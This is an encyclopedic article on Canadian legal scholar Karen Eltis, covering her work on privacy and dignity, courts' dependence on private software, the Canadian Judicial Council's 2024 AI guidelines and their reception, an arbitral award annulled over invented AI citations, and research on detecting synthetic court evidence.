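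Kasirer cited Eltis three times. He first cited the second edition of her book for the point that people may settle a case prematurely to avoid disclosing sensitive information. He then cited her 2011 article for the usefulness of "understanding privacy as predicated on dignity" when digital communications raise new problems. Finally, he cited the book again, with two other authors, for the idea that losing control of sensitive information damages dignity. The citation of the article is the most significant because it is the only source in its paragraph, at the stage where he was deciding which kind of privacy should count. He cited other scholars on practical obscurity, the starting point of her article.

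The judgment accepted part of what Eltis had argued ten years earlier. Kasirer agreed that fear of exposure can keep people from suing, but warned against treating privacy and access to justice as the same interest. A witness, for example, did not choose the lawsuit and cannot end it by withdrawing, but dignity protects the witness too. The idea of dignity comes from the other half of Eltis's argument, the civil law view that privacy belongs to the person. Basing privacy on dignity could help someone like the Quebec woman who lost her bid for anonymity in 2007, because Kasirer listed stigmatized medical conditions among the sensitive facts that courts had already protected.

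Eltis did not necessarily bring about the change. Just before citing her article, Kasirer spent three paragraphs on Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure, which allows exceptions to open hearings to preserve dignity. He also relied on the court's earlier judgments linking privacy with dignity, including one from 1989, so he could have reached the same result without her. A citation shows that someone in the judge's chambers knew the work and thought it supported the sentence, but not whether the judge took the idea from it or added the reference afterwards. Even so, three citations in a unanimous judgment, one of them on a central step, are good evidence that the court took her seriously on this subject.

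### Courts on other people's software

When the Covid-19 pandemic closed courtrooms in 2020, the Supreme Court began to hold hearings on Zoom, a commercial video service. Soon afterwards, CBA National Magazine asked Eltis about the possible downsides of such a rapid change. She favoured going digital, because a court that stops working also loses the public's trust. But she thought courts could not adopt Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things".

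She also warned that elderly litigants, people with disabilities and people without a lawyer might struggle with an online hearing, and that a parent at home with children might have nowhere quiet to attend one. She wanted criminal cases considered separately because of the risks to due process. She thought private online dispute resolution, in which the parties settle a case outside the courts, worked best between parties of similar strength and was a poor substitute for a judge when an ordinary person faced a large company.

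She worried more about suppliers. Courts had no shared platform and few explicit rules for working with private companies, so they had turned to services such as Dropbox, which often stored the data outside Canada. She said the greatest danger was "operating in a vacuum". Australia's judiciary had considered a central platform, and Germany had built a secure system for lawyers to send and file documents. She was interested in systems reserved for the courts and isolated from the rest of government.

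She developed the concern in a chapter on judicial independence and "the corporate 'custodians' of digital tools", published in French and English in 2023. Its title calls on courts to "scrutinize" their reliance on private platforms as "essential infrastructure". The chapter extends her earlier argument about government servers. Even Chief Justice Lamer's broad definition of government does not cover a software company, which has no authority under the state. Such a company can still raise its price, withdraw a product or change its terms when a court has no practical alternative. Depending on the system, its staff may also be able to see draft judgments, or a foreign government may order it to hand them over.

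There is still a good case for commercial systems. Eltis acknowledged in the interview that large companies have the money and expertise to protect data, while an institution that builds its own system gains control but may lack the resources to run it safely. Commercial services were also ready to use in 2020. A platform built for the courts needs public money, so it could make judges dependent on the government, which is a party to many of their cases. A private supplier may be more independent when the state is being sued. Much depends on the contract, which can require storage in Canada, encryption keys that only the court holds, and a way to move the files to a competitor. Eltis's demand for a framework is compatible with buying such a service, and is more persuasive than a general preference for public ownership would be.

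### The Mundell Medal

Eltis won the 2023 David Walter Mundell Medal, which Ontario's Ministry of the Attorney General gives for legal writing. Ian Scott, the attorney general who founded it in 1986, wanted it to be "a kind of Pulitzer Prize for legal writing". According to the Government of Ontario's *Mundell Medal*, it rewards literary craftsmanship, clear expression and expertise, in recent work or over a whole career.

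Eltis received the Mundell Medal for her writing on the legal, ethical and social questions that digital technology raises, according to the University of Ottawa's announcement, *Karen Eltis, Mundell Medal*. The announcement cites her book and the chapter on private platforms. Justice Eileen Gillese of the Court of Appeal for Ontario, who chaired the selection committee, called her work on technology and the justice system "pioneering" and said that working in two languages and two legal traditions enriched it. The ministry that awards the medal also administers Ontario's courts, so it is one of the bodies that would have to act on her advice about suppliers.

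## Artificial intelligence in Canadian courts, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 some Canadian judges were using generative AI. Others may have been using it without realizing it, because Google and Microsoft had built it into their word processors and e-mail. The Canadian Judicial Council had been issuing guidance on court technology since 2002, and Eltis prepared its advice on AI with Martin Felsky. The nine-page *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) begins with a ban on delegating decisions, then sets out seven guidelines.

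The guidelines are dated September 2024, and the Council released them on 24 October. In its announcement, the Canadian Judicial Council (2024) called them "aspirational and advisory", so they do not bind judges. The title page names Felsky and Eltis, but the Council credited the drafting to its Technology Committee, which consists of chief justices, other judges and an academic expert. Perhaps the two wrote a text that the committee then revised. Either way, readers cannot safely assume that any particular sentence expresses Eltis's personal view.

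### The ban on delegation

Felsky and Eltis write that judges alone are responsible for their decisions and may not delegate them to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". Even a program that never made a legal error would have no authority to decide a case, because the law gives that authority to the judge.

Judges may still ask a clerk about a point of law, have an assistant proofread a draft, or use a spell-checker or dictation software. Felsky and Eltis also describe language models as powerful tools for research, editing and translation. They do not settle many of the cases in between, such as a judge who decides who wins and then asks a program to write the reasons. The outcome would be the judge's own, but the judge would lose a check, because judges sometimes discover while writing reasons that their first impression was wrong.

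### Who may supervise a court's software

In Guideline 1, Felsky and Eltis argue that Parliament cannot give a state agency outside the legislative and judicial branches the power to oversee AI used "by and before constitutionally independent courts". An agency that could inspect or forbid a court's software would have some influence over how judges work.

Felsky and Eltis have the same worry about suppliers that Eltis raised in her 2023 chapter on private platforms. Whoever selects a system's training data influences what it produces, and a company may design for efficiency or profit. Public money does not solve the problem, because the officials who buy the system can also influence its design. They imagine a government that sets up an AI platform for settling disputes to reduce a backlog. Even if the government meant well, the platform could draw cases away from independent judges, who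 interpret and develop the law as well as resolve disputes.

At the time, Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Part 3 of Bill C-27, which the government had introduced in 2022. Felsky and Eltis grouped it with a federal directive on automated decisions and a voluntary code on generative AI, and described all three as meant to regulate government agencies and administrative decision-making. That description fits the directive better than AIDA, which mainly concerned private business and exempted federal government institutions. In late 2023, however, the responsible minister proposed amendments that would have classed AI as "high-impact", and so subject to the heaviest duties, when a court or administrative body used it in making a determination about a party. An AI and data commissioner would have helped enforce the act, but Guideline 1 rules out giving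 a commissioner power over courts.

Bill C-27 lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so no court had to decide whether Felsky and Eltis were right. They cite no judgment for the claim. It can't mean that courts are exempt from legislation, because under Guideline 3 they must obey the laws on privacy, intellectual property and crime. The objection must be to supervision by an executive agency, and it is strongest for software that judges themselves use. A regulator would interfere much less if it checked the company selling the software and left the court free to choose among approved products. The words "and before" are harder to defend, because they seem to cover software used by lawyers and litigants, and an agency would help the courts by stopping a company from selling those users a research tool that invents cases.

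### The other six guidelines

Under Guideline 2, judges should use AI only in ways consistent with the courts' core values and with judicial ethics, which include impartiality, diligence and accessibility. In practice, this means watching for bias in its output and choosing tools that people with disabilities can use. Guideline 3 concerns the law. A court could become an unwitting accomplice if it uses a product that a company trained on copyrighted work or personal information without permission. Some training material, such as hate speech that American law protects, may be legal where the company collected it but illegal in Canada.

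Guideline 4 is about security. A busy judge might, for example, paste a draft judgment into a free translation website to get an English version. Even if the judge decided the case alone, the text has left the court, and the company may store it, let its staff read it or use it to train another system. A leak could reveal the identity of a witness whom the final version would have kept anonymous. The court cannot recall the copy, a point Eltis made in 2011 about court files on the internet. Felsky and Eltis add that videoconferencing services can now transcribe and summarize confidential meetings, so judges need to know who can read the results.

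Guideline 5 requires any AI tool in court applications to give understandable explanations of its output. Felsky and Eltis compare this to a judge's duty to give reasons. Law360's *Duty to give AI reasons* endorses the comparison because people cannot properly contest a decision that no one can explain. A weakness of the comparison is that a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its answer, so a product could meet the wording of the guideline without making anyone more accountable.

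Guidelines 6 and 7 are for administrators. Before a court introduces AI, they should assess its likely effects on independence, workload, privacy, access to justice and the court's reputation, preferably through a pilot project, and repeat the assessment as the product changes. The guidelines also call for training before anyone uses AI. Felsky and Eltis want judges to verify what AI gives them "if at all possible", but warn in a footnote that human verification may stop being achievable as models develop.

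### What courts made of them

Lawyers disagreed about how much the guidelines had settled. Torys, in *AI will not be judging you*, welcomed them as a clear statement of the judiciary's approach. Daniel Escott, a research fellow at the University of Victoria's Artificial Intelligence Risk and Regulation Lab, had drafted similar guidelines. In *CJC AI Guidelines for Canadian Courts Leave Room for Improvement*, a column for the legal website Slaw, he called the Council's guidelines a useful start but premature. He thought the Council should have waited until courts had tried AI and learned what worked.

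Most of Escott's complaints were about missing detail. Felsky and Eltis tell courts to assess the impact of AI and train their staff but do not explain how, and few courts have the expertise to work this out themselves. They do not properly distinguish generative AI from systems that make automated decisions, which raise different risks. They discuss human rights only briefly, although a program that predicts reoffending could affect whether someone gets bail. Escott also wanted a firmer rule that AI must not replace human judgment. The preamble is already very firm on this point, though he is right that it does not tell a judge how much checking is enough.

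A reader replied under the column that the Council has limited authority over individual judges, and that the courts must set their own policies and have the resources to do so. The Council's limited authority explains much of the vagueness. The claim about resources now looks weaker, since the Quebec Court of Appeal said in 2026 that its resources for evaluating and installing AI were "more than limited".

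One of Escott's objections concerned judicial independence, which the Supreme Court of Canada has divided into security of tenure, financial security and administrative independence. He argued that AI could threaten only the last, which the court defined narrowly in 1985 as control over matters such as assigning judges, scheduling hearings and directing staff. He thought Felsky and Eltis had relied on hypothetical dangers without showing how AI would affect any of these matters. But all three protections exist to preserve a judge's freedom to decide without outside pressure, and a supplier whose product steered judges towards certain results would threaten that freedom without affecting their tenure or salary.

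Mach (2026) reported in a *Canadian Lawyer* survey how Canada's courts were dealing with generative AI. The Superior Court of Quebec has no AI policy for its support staff because they work for the provincial government and the court does not govern them. It has no AI expert of its own because it depends on the justice ministry for staffing. In British Columbia, court staff have access to Microsoft's AI assistant because they are members of the provincial public service. Direction of staff is on the 1985 list, so these arrangements raise the question of independence even under Escott's narrow definition.

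Of the 51 courts that *Canadian Lawyer* contacted, 21 replied, and 11 said the guidelines shape their judges' approach. One was the Supreme Court of Canada, which declined to answer the detailed questions but said it follows the guidelines. Nova Scotia's courts, which account for six entries in the survey, endorsed the guidelines together on the recommendation of a shared technology committee, so the 11 courts made fewer than 11 separate decisions. The Nova Scotia courts include the Provincial Court, whose judges the Council does not oversee.

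Courts that follow the guidelines have different rules on using AI. The British Columbia Court of Appeal lets its law clerks use an AI search tool that returns a list of cases, and consult AI summaries but not cite them. The Quebec Court of Appeal had several judges test legal AI software for some weeks, found many problems and barred judges and staff from using it for the time being.

The Superior Court of Quebec ran the kind of pilot that Guideline 6 recommends. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges, about 11 percent of its bench, used Microsoft tools for tasks such as revising text, translating and finding legislation. The court kept the data in Canada, disabled web browsing and barred the judges from drafting rulings with the tools. It documented fewer than ten hallucinations, in which AI invents a fact or source, across 893 sessions. Of the respondents, 84 percent found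 the tools useful without loss of their professional autonomy. The court also reported that a supplier's update can change how a tool behaves, which leaves the court dependent on the company even when the data stays in Canada.

### An arbitrator's invented authorities

According to her University of Ottawa profile, one of the world's first decisions on the use of AI by judicial decision-makers cited the guidelines. The profile does not name the case, but the description fits the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). A residential care home had claimed an estimated $1,225,000 from a public health authority for a period in which it had places available but no residents. The authority replied that the home had missed a 90-day deadline to give notice of the dispute. In August 2025 an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot,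 agreed and dismissed the claim. He cited in support a scholarly article, three judgments and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed.

Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award on 22 April 2026. He reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. He quoted the guidelines' ban on delegation, attributing it to the Council, and in a footnote cited Felsky and Eltis for a similar statement by a New York commission on judicial conduct. The guidelines are for judges, not arbitrators, so they served only as an analogy. Sheehan also relied on the secrecy of deliberations and on earlier judgments about the value of written reasons. He could probably have reached the same result without the guidelines.

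Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the case as the first publicly reported annulment of an arbitral award over AI-generated reasoning. It also quotes Jeanniot, who told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he did not check. By this account, he decided the case himself and delegated only the search for supporting authorities.

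Sheehan went further and inferred that Jeanniot had delegated his decision-making power and given up his role of reviewing the result, because every authority cited was false and they were central to the reasoning. Invented citations prove that nobody checked them, but they are weaker evidence that a program made the decision. The annulment doesn't depend entirely on that inference, since Sheehan also found that a proper check might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. He added that an award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. His judgment therefore partly addresses the middle ground that Felsky and Eltis left open. A decision-maker who signs reasoning without checking its foundations risks having the decision annulled, even if he reached the result himself.

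The judgment also exposes a mistake in the guidelines. Felsky and Eltis cite *Haghshenas*, a 2023 Federal Court case, as a challenge to an immigration decision made with input from generative AI. The health authority relied on the same case before Sheehan, who pointed out that an officer had made the decision using a program called Chinook. According to the immigration department, Chinook is an Excel-based tool that displays files and uses no AI. The mistake is small, but it supports Escott's complaint that the guidelines do not distinguish carefully enough between kinds of software.

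Outside the Council, Eltis published a French-language article on technology in the justice system in the *McGill Law Journal* in 2024. She is also a member of the New York City Bar's AI committee.

### Detecting synthetic evidence

In November 2025 Eltis joined a research team that wants to help courts examine synthetic evidence, meaning material made or altered with AI. A lawyer can expose an invented judgment by looking it up, but there is no comparable index for photographs or recordings. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*, reported that the team would receive $700,000 over two years. The money comes through the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in 2024. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman, who teaches computer science at Waterloo and law at Osgoode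 Hall, direct the project. Its members also include researchers from Western University, Waterloo and the University of British Columbia.

The team plans a free, open-source tool for judges, court staff and people without lawyers. Grossman told The Canadian Press that commercial detectors are opaque and often mistake genuine material for fake, and that experts cost too much for an ordinary family dispute (*Real or fake?*, CFJC Today, 2025). She wants the tool to show a confidence level and the reasons for it. Open code would also let a court have outsiders inspect the tool, which a proprietary product may not allow. In the University of Ottawa's announcement, Eltis linked the project to both judicial independence and the integrity of evidence, and said that recent cases, including Canadian ones, showed an urgent need to act.

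Her concern about independence also applies to the tool. According to CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*, the tool should support human judgment without replacing it. A judge who excluded a video only because a program gave it a high score would come close to delegating the decision, which the guidelines forbid.

In March 2026 the team was still assembling examples to train the system, pairing real documents and images with closely matched fakes. Wilbur (2026), in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, reported that the team also planned contests in which outsiders would try to get forgeries past the detector. In June the team released *The CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus for Detecting AI-Generated Evidence*, a paper on a dataset for studying the realistic documents that generative models can now produce. PulseAugur, a site that tracks AI research,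 lists Eltis among the paper's eleven authors.

Eltis also co-wrote a paper on photographs, a subject that Christina Spiesel had found missing from Eltis's 2012 book. For *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues collected 720 authentic images and made 785 false ones, covering surveillance footage, dashcam stills and ordinary snapshots. In 349 of the false images they changed the conditions of a scene, such as the weather or the time of day. In 301 they altered a detail that could matter in court, such as by removing a person or changing the colour of a traffic light. They generated the other 135 from scratch. Most came from a single instruction to a commercial image generator, because the researchers wanted to imitate a litigant with no special skill.

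The team then ran four publicly available detectors on the collection without further training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best detector scored 0.674, but only 0.55 on dashcam images. At its standard setting, it caught 47 percent of the false images and wrongly flagged 22 percent of the authentic ones. The team also made a few fakes by hand in Photoshop, and the detector missed all of them.

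The results would probably be worse in a courtroom, because about half of the test images were fake, while most exhibits are presumably genuine. If ten photographs in a hundred were fake, this detector would catch about five of them but also flag about twenty genuine ones, so four out of five flags would be wrong. McConvey and colleagues consider flagging a genuine photograph the more damaging error in court. That error would also help anyone who wanted to dismiss a real photograph as a fake.

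These figures are for existing detectors. The tool the team is building may do better after training on evidence of this kind. Grossman has said that it need not catch the most sophisticated criminals if it can catch the fakes people make for family court with a phone and a free program. The test suggests that even this will be difficult, since most of the images the best detector missed were simple fakes of that kind.
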